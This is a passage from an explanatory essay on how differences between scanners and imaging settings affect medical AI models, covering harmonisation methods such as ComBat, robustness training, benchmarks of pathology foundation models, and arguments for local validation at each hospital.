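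The German guideline sets a minimum field strength of 1.5 tesla and a maximum slice thickness of 3 mm for the brain. Its tables give echo times only for susceptibility-weighted imaging, a type of scan that is sensitive to iron. These are minimums (20 or 35 milliseconds, depending on the sequence and the magnet), and the panel advises hospitals to use whichever version of the scan is most readily available on their machine. Unlike the international guideline, the German one leaves this scan out of the core protocol, partly because few patients need it and because German hospitals lack the scanner time and the reimbursement.

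These guidelines are for radiologists, who can usually interpret images despite differences in contrast. Wattjes and colleagues note that a 3-tesla magnet reveals more small lesions than a 1.5-tesla one but seldom changes whether a patient meets the diagnostic criteria. A model's scores can shift with much smaller changes, so a protocol uniform enough for radiologists may still allow too much variation for a model.

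Hospitals don't always follow existing recommendations. Tortora, Tranfa and colleagues (2021), in *Walk Your Talk*, surveyed 46 Italian neuroradiologists about how they image MS. Forty acquired a three-dimensional FLAIR scan, as experts advise. Of the 30 who acquired a two-dimensional T2-weighted scan, half used slices thicker than 3 mm. Forty routinely gave a contrast agent at follow-up, against the guidelines, and only five recorded the slice thickness in their reports. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, so adherence elsewhere may well be worse. *Diagnosis and management of multiple sclerosis*, by British specialists, found that published guidelines don't translate easily into different clinical settings and proposed a minimum protocol that a district hospital could manage.

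### Making images comparable afterwards

Where hospitals have already collected inconsistent data, researchers try to remove the differences by harmonisation, which means processing the data after collection.

The simplest method is intensity normalisation. The brightness values in most MRI scans have no fixed unit, so a program subtracts the average brightness of the brain from every point and divides by the standard deviation. This removes differences in overall brightness or range, but it can't fully undo a change of echo time. The two tissues in the earlier example have T2 values of 100 and 200 milliseconds. A program can rescale the scan taken at an echo time of 150 milliseconds so that both tissues are as bright as they would be at 84 milliseconds. A lesion with a T2 of 400 milliseconds is then about 5% too bright, because each tissue's signal fades at its own rate.

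Pathologists have a similar problem with colour. They dye thin slices of tissue, usually purple for cell nuclei and pink for the rest. The shades vary with the laboratory's chemicals and the slide scanner. Stain normalisation estimates how much of each dye is present at every point, then redraws the image to match the dye shades and strengths of a reference slide.

Normalisation may still leave differences in the measurements researchers take from the images. In *Regional brain morphology and current antidepressant use*, researchers pooled brain scans from 32 groups of participants and processed them with the same software and quality checks. Differences between sites remained, so they applied a statistical correction called ComBat.

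### How ComBat works

ComBat began in genetics and has become the standard way to harmonise measurements from MRI scans, according to Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*. It works on numbers such as the volume of a brain region, and treats the measurement y of patient j at site i as a sum:

y_ij = α + β·x_ij + γ_i + δ_i·ε_ij

Here α is the overall average, x_ij holds known facts about the patient, such as age and sex, and β is their effect. The last term, ε_ij, is the patient's individual deviation. The site can affect the measurement in two ways. It adds a constant, γ_i, and it stretches or shrinks individual deviations by a factor, δ_i. ComBat estimates α and β from all the data, then γ and δ for each site, and removes the site's effects:

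harmonised y_ij = (y_ij − α − β·x_ij − γ_i) / δ_i + α + β·x_ij

Suppose hospitals A and B each measure the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, in healthy volunteers of the same age. The average volume is 3.5 mL on A's scanner, which is the reference, and 3.9 mL on B's, where the values are 1.2 times as spread out. For hospital B, the shift γ is therefore 0.4 mL and the scale δ is 1.2. A volunteer whose hippocampus measures 3.3 mL at B gets a harmonised value of (3.3 − 3.5 − 0.4) / 1.2 + 3.5 = 3.0 mL, which is what A's scanner would have shown.

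Estimates from a few patients are noisy, so ComBat pulls each region's offset towards the average offset of all regions at that site. The weight on the region's own estimate is Jτ² / (Jτ² + δ²), where J is the number of patients at the site and τ² measures how much the offsets vary between regions. If τ² is 0.05 and δ² is 1, the weight is 0.5 for a site with 20 patients and 0.9 for a site with 180.

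The original ComBat method aligns every site to the average of all sites, so adding a hospital changes the correction for the others. Jodoin and colleagues recommend aligning each site to one fixed reference dataset instead. They also point out that ComBat wrongly assumes age has the same effect on measurements at every site. If a scanner multiplies every measurement by 1.2, it also multiplies the effect of age by 1.2.

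### When one site has sicker patients

ComBat treats any difference between sites that x doesn't explain as an effect of the scanners. Suppose the hippocampus averages 3.5 mL in people without Alzheimer's disease and 2.5 mL in people with it. At hospital A, 20% of patients have the disease, so the average is 3.3 mL. At hospital B, 80% have it and the scanner adds 0.4 mL to every measurement, so the average is 3.1 mL. ComBat adds 0.2 mL to each of B's measurements to match A's average, when it should subtract 0.4 mL.

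| Patients at hospital B | True volume | B's scanner | After ComBat | After ComBat with diagnosis in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disease | 3.5 mL | 3.9 mL | 4.1 mL | 3.5 mL |
| With the disease | 2.5 mL | 2.9 mL | 3.1 mL | 2.5 mL |

A tool with a cut-off of 3.0 mL would have classified the average patient with the disease correctly before the correction and wrongly after it.

ComBat's defenders reply that analysts should include the diagnosis in x, so that the method compares patients with the same diagnosis. This gives the right answer in the last column, and it suits research in which everyone already has a diagnosis. It is harder to use in a diagnostic tool, because a new patient has no diagnosis to enter. When δ is 1, as in this example, this doesn't matter, because x cancels out of the formula and the tool only has to subtract 0.4. But if B's scanner also stretched deviations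 by a factor of 1.2, x would not cancel, and the same patient's harmonised volume would be 0.17 mL lower if the analyst entered "disease" instead of "healthy". In a test on past patients, entering the known diagnosis would then leak the answer to the model.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues measured both problems in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024). In one experiment, they took 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 without from one site, and 10 with and 100 without from another. The second experiment was on whether intensive care patients with sepsis survived. Almost all the patients from ten hospitals had died, and almost all those from ten others had lived. They repeated both experiments with equal shares of each group at every site. The table gives the AUROCs.

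| Task | Patients at each site | No harmonisation | ComBat without the outcome | ComBat with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia or impairment | Mostly one group | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or impairment | Equal shares | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis | Mostly one group | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Death from sepsis | Equal shares | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The falls to 0.64 and 0.57 overstate the harm. In the unbalanced dementia data, a rule that used only the site would have an AUROC of 0.91, so some of the 0.81 probably came from recognising the site, as with the pneumonia model. Harmonisation is meant to remove that clue. But 0.64 is also below the 0.71 from balanced data, which suggests that ComBat also removed real signs of disease. With equal shares, ComBat neither harmed nor improved the predictions.

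Nieto and colleagues propose harmonising each new patient's data once under every possible diagnosis and training a second model to combine the resulting predictions. On simulated data in which only the site predicted the label, the method cut accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the data contained a real signal, accuracy hardly changed.

Most people who have a brain scan have it because a doctor suspects something, and including people who are ill can distort the correction for differences between scanners. David and Jodoin (2026), in *Robust-ComBat*, measured this effect in diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. They assembled artificial sites of 100 people each, added known scanner effects and used the ComBat correction method to remove them. In the worst-corrected tenth of measurements, the average error was 0.30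 standard deviations when 3% of people at the site had a neurological or psychiatric condition and 0.64 when 80% did. Estimating the correction from healthy people alone reduced the error at 80% to 0.41. A small neural network that screened out people with abnormal scans did about as well (0.39) without needing anyone's diagnosis, but it requires at least 30 patients per site and exactly the same set of measurements it was trained on.

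Another reply is to measure the scanner effect directly with travelling subjects, volunteers who are scanned at every site. Because the volunteers are the same everywhere, any consistent difference between their scans comes from the machines. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* uses such volunteers to separate differences between scanners from differences between the people each site recruits, and warns that ComBat may remove both. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, 14 travellers visited four scanners, and measurements of 40 of 82 brain regions differed between scanners. ComBat and the travelling-subject correction each improved agreement from 0.60 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. *Utility of Harmonisation for Fixel‐Based Metrics* also found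 that ComBat reduced scanner effects in travellers and in Alzheimer's data. These results show that ComBat can correct for scanners, but agreement between scans of the same people doesn't show whether the correction preserves differences between sick and healthy people.

Both remedies cost money. David and Jodoin say that each site needs 16 to 32 healthy people, and that clinics are typically unwilling to scan them just for harmonisation. Sites would also have to rescan the travellers or phantoms whenever the equipment changed.

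### A phantom made of fruit

Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, tested which radiomics features stay stable when the imaging protocol changes. Radiomics features are numbers that describe the shape, brightness and texture of a region of an image. The team used scans from five MRI sequences of a phantom made of four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions. The items were repositioned between scans, and the phantom was turned by 90 degrees for some. The team calculated 107 features for each item and trained a model based on decision trees to identify it. Earlier work had found that eight of the features were stable across all five sequences.

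They scored the models by F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect model. Models with the eight stable features averaged 0.98 within a single sequence. When models were trained on T2 mapping and tested on the other sequences, the stable features still gave 0.86, while all 107 features gave 0.29, close to the 0.25 or so expected from guessing among four equally common fruits. The paper puts the drop in F1 with all features at 40% in one place and about 70% in another, so the size of the typical drop is unclear. Even with the stable features, models trained on T2-HASTE, a fast sequence, reached only 0.30 to 0.41 in the tests that also changed how the fruits were outlined.

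The figure of 0.98 supports uniform protocols, as does the fall to 0.29 without them. But the five sequences are designed to produce different kinds of image, so they differ more than two hospitals' versions of one sequence would. The stable features are also mostly measures of shape and overall brightness. Those are enough to distinguish a kiwi from an onion, but texture may matter more for distinguishing a harmless tumour from a dangerous one, and discarding the unstable features would then remove information needed for the diagnosis.

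### Learning from the scanner's settings

Hospitals that can't use the same imaging settings can still record the ones they use. In work from July 2026, Avci and colleagues used such records to train a model on 169,634 brain scans from 40,005 patients at two London hospital trusts. The archive covered just three years but contained 21,660 different combinations of settings, which suggests how far ordinary practice is from a uniform protocol. The researchers merged near-identical combinations into 1,415 groups.

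One network turned each scan into a list of numbers, and another did the same for a sentence describing the scan's settings. Training made the lists for scans and sentences from the same group more similar, and those from different groups less similar. Scans in a group came from different people, so the lists came to represent the settings more than the anatomy. A third network split each scan into an anatomical map and a code for its contrast. Combining one scan's map with another's code produces an image of the first brain as if the second scanner had taken it.

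Tissue volumes measured from several types of scan in the same session varied less with the maps (16% on average) than with the raw scans (28%). In ten volunteers who had visited several scanners, harmonisation reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from 0.79 to 0.42 and left estimates of the volunteers' ages about as good as before. The benefit for diagnosis is less certain. When an Alzheimer's classifier was trained on Siemens scanners and tested on GE ones, the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 0.65 with the maps and 0.60 with raw scans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Avci and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partially separates disease from scanner settings, so it could treat signs of disease as scanner effects, much as ComBat can.

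The same model can check the records for errors. The researchers corrupted the recorded settings for half of a set of test scans, then used the model to look for scans that did not match their descriptions. It detected gross errors, such as a time in the wrong unit, with an AUROC of 0.976 or higher, but subtly wrong labels were harder to find.

### Why hospitals use different settings

Some of the variation comes from equipment that hospitals can't quickly replace. Two-thirds of the Italian neuroradiologists mostly used 1.5-tesla scanners, and a protocol that required 3 tesla would exclude their patients. A protocol that every machine could follow would not make full use of the newer ones. Protocols also have to change as medicine does. The 2024 criteria for MS gave new weight to the optic nerve and to iron-sensitive scans, so a hospital that had stopped updating its protocol in 2021 to suit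 a model would now lack images that can help with the diagnosis.

In an emergency, speed matters more than consistency. A patient with a suspected stroke can't wait for a long research-quality scan, and a confused patient may not lie still for one. In these cases radiologists choose fast sequences such as T2-HASTE, whose images are less blurred by movement. A model that works only on the full protocol couldn't be used for some of the patients who most need a quick answer.

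Staff also adjust settings to the patient's size and weight, as Posselt and colleagues note, and add or omit scans depending on what they suspect. Forbidding these changes would give the model more consistent data but produce worse images for some patients. Requiring hospitals to store accurate settings with every scan would avoid this problem, because radiologists could still choose the settings. But these records help only if the model, or the people who test it, can use them.

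## The view that models should be trained to tolerate variation

Developers who hold this view expect hospitals to keep using different scanners and settings. It is also cheaper for one developer to train a model that copes with these differences than for thousands of hospitals to change how they work. Radiologists already read scans from old and new machines, which suggests the images usually contain enough information for a diagnosis.

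Write z for the patient's anatomy and a for the scanner's settings. The scan, x, depends on both. A tolerant model f gives nearly the same output for two scans of the same anatomy:

f(x(z, a)) ≈ f(x(z, a′))

for any settings a and a′ that hospitals use. Training can't achieve this where a scan lacks the necessary information, as when a lesion is too small for the slice thickness. A model can also meet the condition by giving every patient the same score, which is useless, so developers have to measure accuracy as well as consistency.

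### Training on more varied images

The most direct way to prepare a model for several scanners is to train it on images from several scanners. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) measured how poorly models can perform without this training. The models were trained to detect dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumour is, in slides of 200 breast cancers from four scanners. Their F1 scores averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, but only 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner.

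Training a model on images from several scanners may not fully remove differences in its performance between them. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), networks trained this way to outline tumours still did better on some scanners than on others. They did worst on a scanner that was included in every training set, so images from some machines may be less suited to the task.

Few teams have images from every scanner, so most also use data augmentation, randomly changing the training images while keeping their labels. A program might rotate an image, blur it, add noise or make it 20% brighter. A tumour keeps its label at any brightness, so relying on brightness doesn't help the network classify it. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in a pathology model after training a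 small add-on to it with strong augmentation.

But simple augmentation can't imitate every change of settings. Two tissues that look equally bright at one echo time can look different at a longer one, because their signals fade at different rates. Adjusting the brightness or contrast of the first image changes both tissues by the same amount, so it can't reveal the difference.

Domain randomisation avoids this problem by training on synthetic images. The best-known example is SynthSeg, a program for outlining brain structures that grew out of work by Billot and colleagues in 2020. Training starts from maps that label every point with a brain structure. A program warps a map slightly, fills each structure with a random brightness, and adds noise, blur and uneven brightness across the image. The network is then trained to recover the map from the image. White matter may be brighter than grey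 matter in one image and darker in the next, so the network has to rely on shape and position.

Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *The role of MRI physics in brain segmentation CNNs*, object that such networks outline what is visible in the image rather than the true anatomy. The border between grey and white matter is gradual, and its apparent position depends on the contrast. A network that follows the visible border will therefore measure different volumes in the same brain when the settings change.

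Random contrast also works better for training models to recognise anatomy than to detect disease. A hippocampus has a recognisable shape and position at any brightness, but a multiple sclerosis lesion stands out on a FLAIR scan mainly because it is brighter than the tissue around it. If a program gave lesions a random brightness, some would match the surrounding tissue and be invisible in the training images.

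### Giving the network the scanner's settings

Physics-informed training replaces the random contrasts with ones that a scanner could produce, and gives the network the scanner settings along with the image. Borges, Shaw and colleagues used it in *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties* (2021) to train networks that outline grey matter, white matter and fluid.

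They started from quantitative maps of 27 people in a study of young-onset Alzheimer's disease. Unlike an ordinary MRI scan, these maps give physical properties at every point. One is the proton density (PD), which is roughly the water content. Another is T1, which describes how quickly the tissue recovers its magnetisation. In MPRAGE, a common type of brain scan, the scanner inverts the magnetisation, waits for the inversion time (TI) and records the signal. It repeats this cycle every TR milliseconds. The brightness of each point is approximately

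b = G × PD × (1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) / (1 + e^(−TR/T1)))

where G is the scanner's gain. Suppose that grey and white matter have the same proton density and T1 values of 1,464 and 965 milliseconds. If TI is 600 and TR is 1,210 milliseconds, white matter is 2.1 times as bright as grey matter. If TI is 1,200 and TR is 1,810 milliseconds, it is only 1.6 times as bright.

Each training step has four parts:

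1. The program picks one person and draws four random combinations of settings, with inversion times between 600 and 1,200 milliseconds.
2. It uses the equation to calculate four images of the same block of that person's brain, then adds noise and uneven brightness.
3. The network receives each image with its settings. Two small layers convert the settings into 40 numbers, which join the image data at an early and a late stage of the network.
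4. The program compares the network's outlines with the correct ones, which the team had derived from the quantitative maps. The correct outlines are the same for all four images, so the program also penalises any difference between the network's internal features for one image and another.

The team tested the method on simulated scans of people who were not in the training data. A person's true volumes are the same in every simulated scan, so any variation in the measured volumes is an error. The table gives the standard deviation of white matter volume as a percentage of its average. SPGR is another common type of scan, for which three settings varied instead of one.

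| Simulated scans | Image only | Settings added | Penalty added | New images at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRAGE, settings within the training range | 1.5% | 0.33% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| MPRAGE, wider range | 5.1% | 2.8% | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| SPGR, settings within the training range | 3.3% | 2.1% | 0.86% | 0.71% |
| SPGR, wider range | 15.9% | 26.5% | 5.9% | 4.5% |

All four networks trained on simulated scans with many different settings. Passing the settings to the network helped in three of the four cases but considerably increased the errors for SPGR scans over the wider range. The penalty produced the largest improvement without making the outlines less accurate. For white matter in MPRAGE scans, their overlap with the correct outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.953 with the first network and 0.962 with the last.

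The team also measured the final network's uncertainty by running it 50 times on each scan with random parts of it switched off and checking how much the volumes varied. They varied more for scans with settings outside the training range, while the variation in the image-only network's volumes hardly changed. A hospital could use such a measure to hold back doubtful results.

The method also worked on real scans. Borges and colleagues took 614 MPRAGE scans from 11 sites in a public autism dataset and, at each site, fitted a line relating age to grey matter's share of the total volume. The lines should agree if the measurements are comparable. At the three sites with the oldest participants, the standard deviation of the lines' intercepts was 0.077 for a network trained on a single combination of settings, 0.034 for standard software followed by ComBat, and 0.027 for the physics-informed network.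 For white matter, standard software with ComBat did slightly better than the physics-informed network (0.020 against 0.023).

A network that trained on the same varied simulated images but never received the settings did at least as well on grey matter, with 0.017. This suggests that, on real scans, varying the training images mattered more than receiving the settings. If so, the method could still work in hospitals that keep poor records of scan settings.

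An earlier version had already worked without such records. Borges, Sudre and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-informed brain MRI segmentation*, had pairs of scans from 22 people, taken in one session with two MPRAGE protocols, but did not know the protocols' settings. They searched for the inversion times that made the volumes from 12 of the pairs agree best, then used those times on the other 10. The average difference between the two scans was 2%, compared with 5% for standard software and 3% for the same software with a linear correction.

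These results are about measuring brain tissue, which is easier to simulate than disease. Training also requires quantitative maps, which hospitals rarely make, and the equation doesn't cover movement or many other faults. The autism sites all used Siemens scanners, so the test provides little evidence about differences between manufacturers.

### What foundation models learn about the hospital

Some researchers go further and claim that a large enough model, pretrained on varied enough data, will tolerate variation without any special training. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that the largest pathology models learn from slides from many laboratories and scanners, so they can be expected to depend less on any one laboratory or scanner. The paper adds that the evidence is mixed.

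A pathology foundation model is a network pretrained on millions of small patches of slide images, usually without diagnoses. It turns each patch into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A team with a particular task, such as grading breast cancer, usually leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. If the embeddings depend strongly on which hospital a slide came from, the output of every classifier that uses them may too.

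de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this dependence in ten public models. They used 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, i, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, and counted how many showed the same cancer (y) and how many came from the same centre (c). The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two totals:

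R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here j runs over the 50 neighbours of patch i, and 1(...) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. UNI2-h and the first Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 had the lowest reported score, 0.74. In the models that scored below 1, the centre had more influence than the cancer on which patches were close together. An index of 1 is a low standard, because embeddings made of random numbers would also score about 1 in this dataset, where two randomly chosen patches are as likely to share a cancer as a centre (21% in each case).

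A simple classifier could identify the centre from the embeddings of each of the ten models with 93% to 99% accuracy, but it identified the cancer with only 69% to 83% accuracy. De Jong and colleagues also tested a small network, not a foundation model, that was designed to be robust. With its embeddings, accuracy was lower for the centre (69%) but also for the cancer (49%).

The centre also affected the mistakes. The team used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and looked at the neighbours that led to wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

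Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published a larger test, the PathoROB benchmark, in June 2026. It covers 20 foundation models, 34 medical centres and about 100,000 patches, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work. The researchers could identify which centre a patch came from using its embedding, with 88% to 98% accuracy.

PathoROB calculates its Robustness Index differently. It counts SO, the neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and OS, the neighbours with another class from the same centre:

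RI = SO / (SO + OS)

This version runs from 0 to 1 and excludes neighbours that share both the class and the centre, or neither, so its values are not comparable with the earlier ratios. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that performance still dropped between centres after stain normalisation of the images was combined with batch correction of the embeddings (the type of correction that ComBat makes).

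The size of a model's training dataset had a correlation of 0.69 with its robustness score. This supports the claim that more data helps but leaves much of the difference between models unexplained. In de Jong and colleagues' test, Phikon-v2 had a lower robustness index than the original Phikon, despite training on more than ten times as many patches. Variety may matter more than quantity. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* reached that conclusion about accuracy, and BIFOLD reports that large models with more diverse training data were among the most robust. A large dataset isn't necessarily varied. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) reports that about 85% of the 3.1 million slides used to train Virchow2 came from a single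 institution.

### The same slides on five scanners

Medical centres differ in their patients and staining as well as their scanners. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026). They scanned 384 breast cancer slides, each from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital, on five machines from three makers. Two of the machines were the same scanner model, as a check.

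The team compared 14 networks, 13 of them pretrained on pathology images. They trained classifiers on a separate American collection to predict the tumour's grade and the status of three markers that guide treatment. The AUROC was mostly similar across the five scanners, although most networks had a consistently lower AUROC for grading on one of them. The predicted probabilities were less stable. For most pairs of scanners, probabilities for the same slides were systematically higher on one scanner than on the other, while the two identical scanners agreed almost perfectly.

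The invented Alzheimer's tool had the same problem on its new scanner. Thiringer and colleagues measured how often a patient's classification stayed the same on all five scanners, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task. With some networks, a patient's result could easily depend on which scanner the laboratory used.

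Newer and larger networks were not reliably more stable. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained on images paired with text, were the most consistent, and the researchers suggest that more diverse training images helped. The most consistent networks did not have the highest AUROCs, but the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. A basic network pretrained on ordinary photographs was poor at the diagnostic tasks. It appeared stable by one measure because its embeddings for the same slide on different scanners were close together, but its embeddings for different patients were almost as close.

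Virchow2 had the highest Robustness Index in the test by de Jong and colleagues but was among the least stable models here. The two tests measure different things, since a network can group patches more by cancer than by hospital and still produce noticeably different embeddings when a laboratory changes its scanner. A hospital choosing a model therefore can't rely on the Robustness Index to predict how much a new scanner will change the model's embeddings.

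Other results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes in stain and scanner. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Adding such slides is an inexpensive remedy for a laboratory that can restain some of its own.

These findings may not carry over to radiology. A laboratory can scan one slide on five scanners in a day, but a patient would need five examinations, and repeated CT scans would add radiation. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested ordinary neural networks, not foundation models, in 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners, and performance fell in 11. On average, the loss was greatest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and smallest for CT, whose brightness values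 have a standard unit. For MRI, the model by Avci and colleagues gave only a small and uncertain benefit on another manufacturer's scanners. The pathology tests also don't cover general-purpose AI models that accept medical images, which are trained on much broader and often undisclosed data.

### Retraining with matched images

If pretraining doesn't make a model tolerant of variation, developers can add a short period of training for that purpose. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, did this with ScanGen, which rewards similar outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. ScanGen adjusts the part of the system that handles one task, so a team has to repeat the training for each new task. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (July 2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, adapted the foundation models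 themselves, ten in all, but did not explain their training method.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) fully describes a method called SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset of 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, so every location in the tissue appears in 91 versions. The researchers used ten stains and five scanners for training and kept the rest for testing.

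Each training step uses 900 locations in two versions, such as one stain on two scanners. The program takes a patch from the first version and measures how similar its embedding is to the embeddings of all 900 patches in the second. In simplified form, the loss for patch i is

Lᵢ = −log( e^(sᵢᵢ/0.07) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/0.07) )

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch i in the first version and patch j in the second. The loss is small when the patch from the same location is much more similar than the other 899. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the right one. The original network stays fixed, and the program trains small added components with less than 5% as many parameters. The researchers selected versions of the models from after only 100 to 200 steps.

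The table gives the PathoROB index and the average AUROC on 38 slide classification tasks from a separate cancer collection, before and after this training.

| Model | Index before | Index after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
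| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

The gains in the index are somewhat inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. The AUROC gains, which don't have this problem, are small, but all seven models improved, so tolerance did not reduce accuracy on these tasks. The models also became better at matching tissue across stains and scanners not used in training. With a new scanner, they picked the right patch out of 256 at least 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before.

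Calibration got worse on average for four of the seven models, three of them by more than the variation between training runs. This matters because calibration was what changed most between scanners in the Stockholm test. The researchers did not repeat that test with the retrained models, so nobody knows whether SPECTRA would make a patient's predicted risk more consistent across scanners.

Accuracy also fell on one set of tasks from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, in 20 of 21 comparisons and by an average of 5 percentage points in those 20. In that collection, certain centres supplied certain cancers, so the original models may have scored well partly by recognising the centre. The retraining may also have removed useful biological information. The differently stained versions came from neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so training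 the model to treat them as identical could make it ignore small but real differences. The SPECTRA paper says that its experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### When recognising the hospital does harm

A model that can recognise the hospital won't necessarily make worse predictions. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on prostate biopsies from nine patients, with one slide each. Embeddings from HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, identified the slide most reliably (90.3%). HistoEncoder was also the most accurate at classifying tissue on slides the classifier had not trained on (59.7%). For Virchow2, the figures were 81.0% and 47.2%. Nine slides are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that embeddings can contain information about both the source and the disease.

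A trained classifier may learn to ignore some of the differences between sites. Meseguer and colleagues used eight foundation models to classify skin tumours on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Models whose embeddings separated the hospitals more clearly tended to be less accurate. This separation explained 43% of the variation in accuracy when the classifier simply compared each slide with the average slide of each tumour type, and 35% when the classifier learned which patches and features to use. The lower figure for the trained classifier fits the idea that it can ignore some site information, but with only eight models the difference is weak evidence.

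Recognising the hospital leads a model to make errors when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data but not where the model is used, as in the pneumonia experiment. BIFOLD describes a pathology model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. Developers can prevent many of these errors by balancing the diagnoses within each hospital's training data, if they have enough cases.

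The hospital where a patient is scanned is sometimes evidence about their diagnosis. A patient at a hospital where a third of chest X-rays show pneumonia is more likely to have it than a patient at one where 1% do. A model that has learned these rates from the images will apply them wrongly at another hospital. It is safer to give the model the local prevalence as a separate number, which each hospital can set and update.

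Developers could also try to delete the site information from the embeddings. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this without also deleting medical information, because hospitals treat different patients and the two kinds of information are therefore likely to overlap. In the simplest case, hospital and disease each correspond to one direction in the embedding, with an angle θ between them. Deleting the hospital's direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the disease signal, which is all of it at 90 degrees, 87% at 60 degrees and half at 30 degrees.

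A model that has learned no link between hospital and disease can still give wrong results on a new scanner because its predicted probabilities can shift, as they did for the Stockholm slides. Correcting the threshold requires running the model on images from the new scanner.

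## The view that each hospital must validate the tool itself

A hospital carries out local validation when it tests a model on images from its own scanner before relying on it. Some statisticians and doctors think every hospital should do this with every tool, however well the tool has done elsewhere. They think a model's accuracy depends on the setting in which it is used. A sensitivity of 0.90 was measured with certain patients, machines and working habits, and a hospital where any of these differ can't assume it will get the same figure.

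Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. One of their examples is a model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The AUROC averaged 0.77, and its 95% prediction interval, the range to expect at a new hospital, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied far more. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see about a quarter of the deaths the model predicted or nearly twice as many. The average across the 24 groups is therefore of little use for judging how well the model would work at any one hospital.

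Van Calster and colleagues also point out that better measurements can make a model's predictions worse. A model trained on noisy blood pressure readings gives blood pressure little weight, and it will still do so at a hospital that measures it carefully. Better data collection therefore doesn't remove the need to test the model again.

A single test is also not enough, because a model's accuracy can change over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, ranked British and Irish patients by risk about equally well from 2001 to 2011, but it increasingly overestimated how many would die. At the start of that period it predicted that 5.6% would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% did.

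In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. They say researchers tend to choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the tool. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order, so they would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

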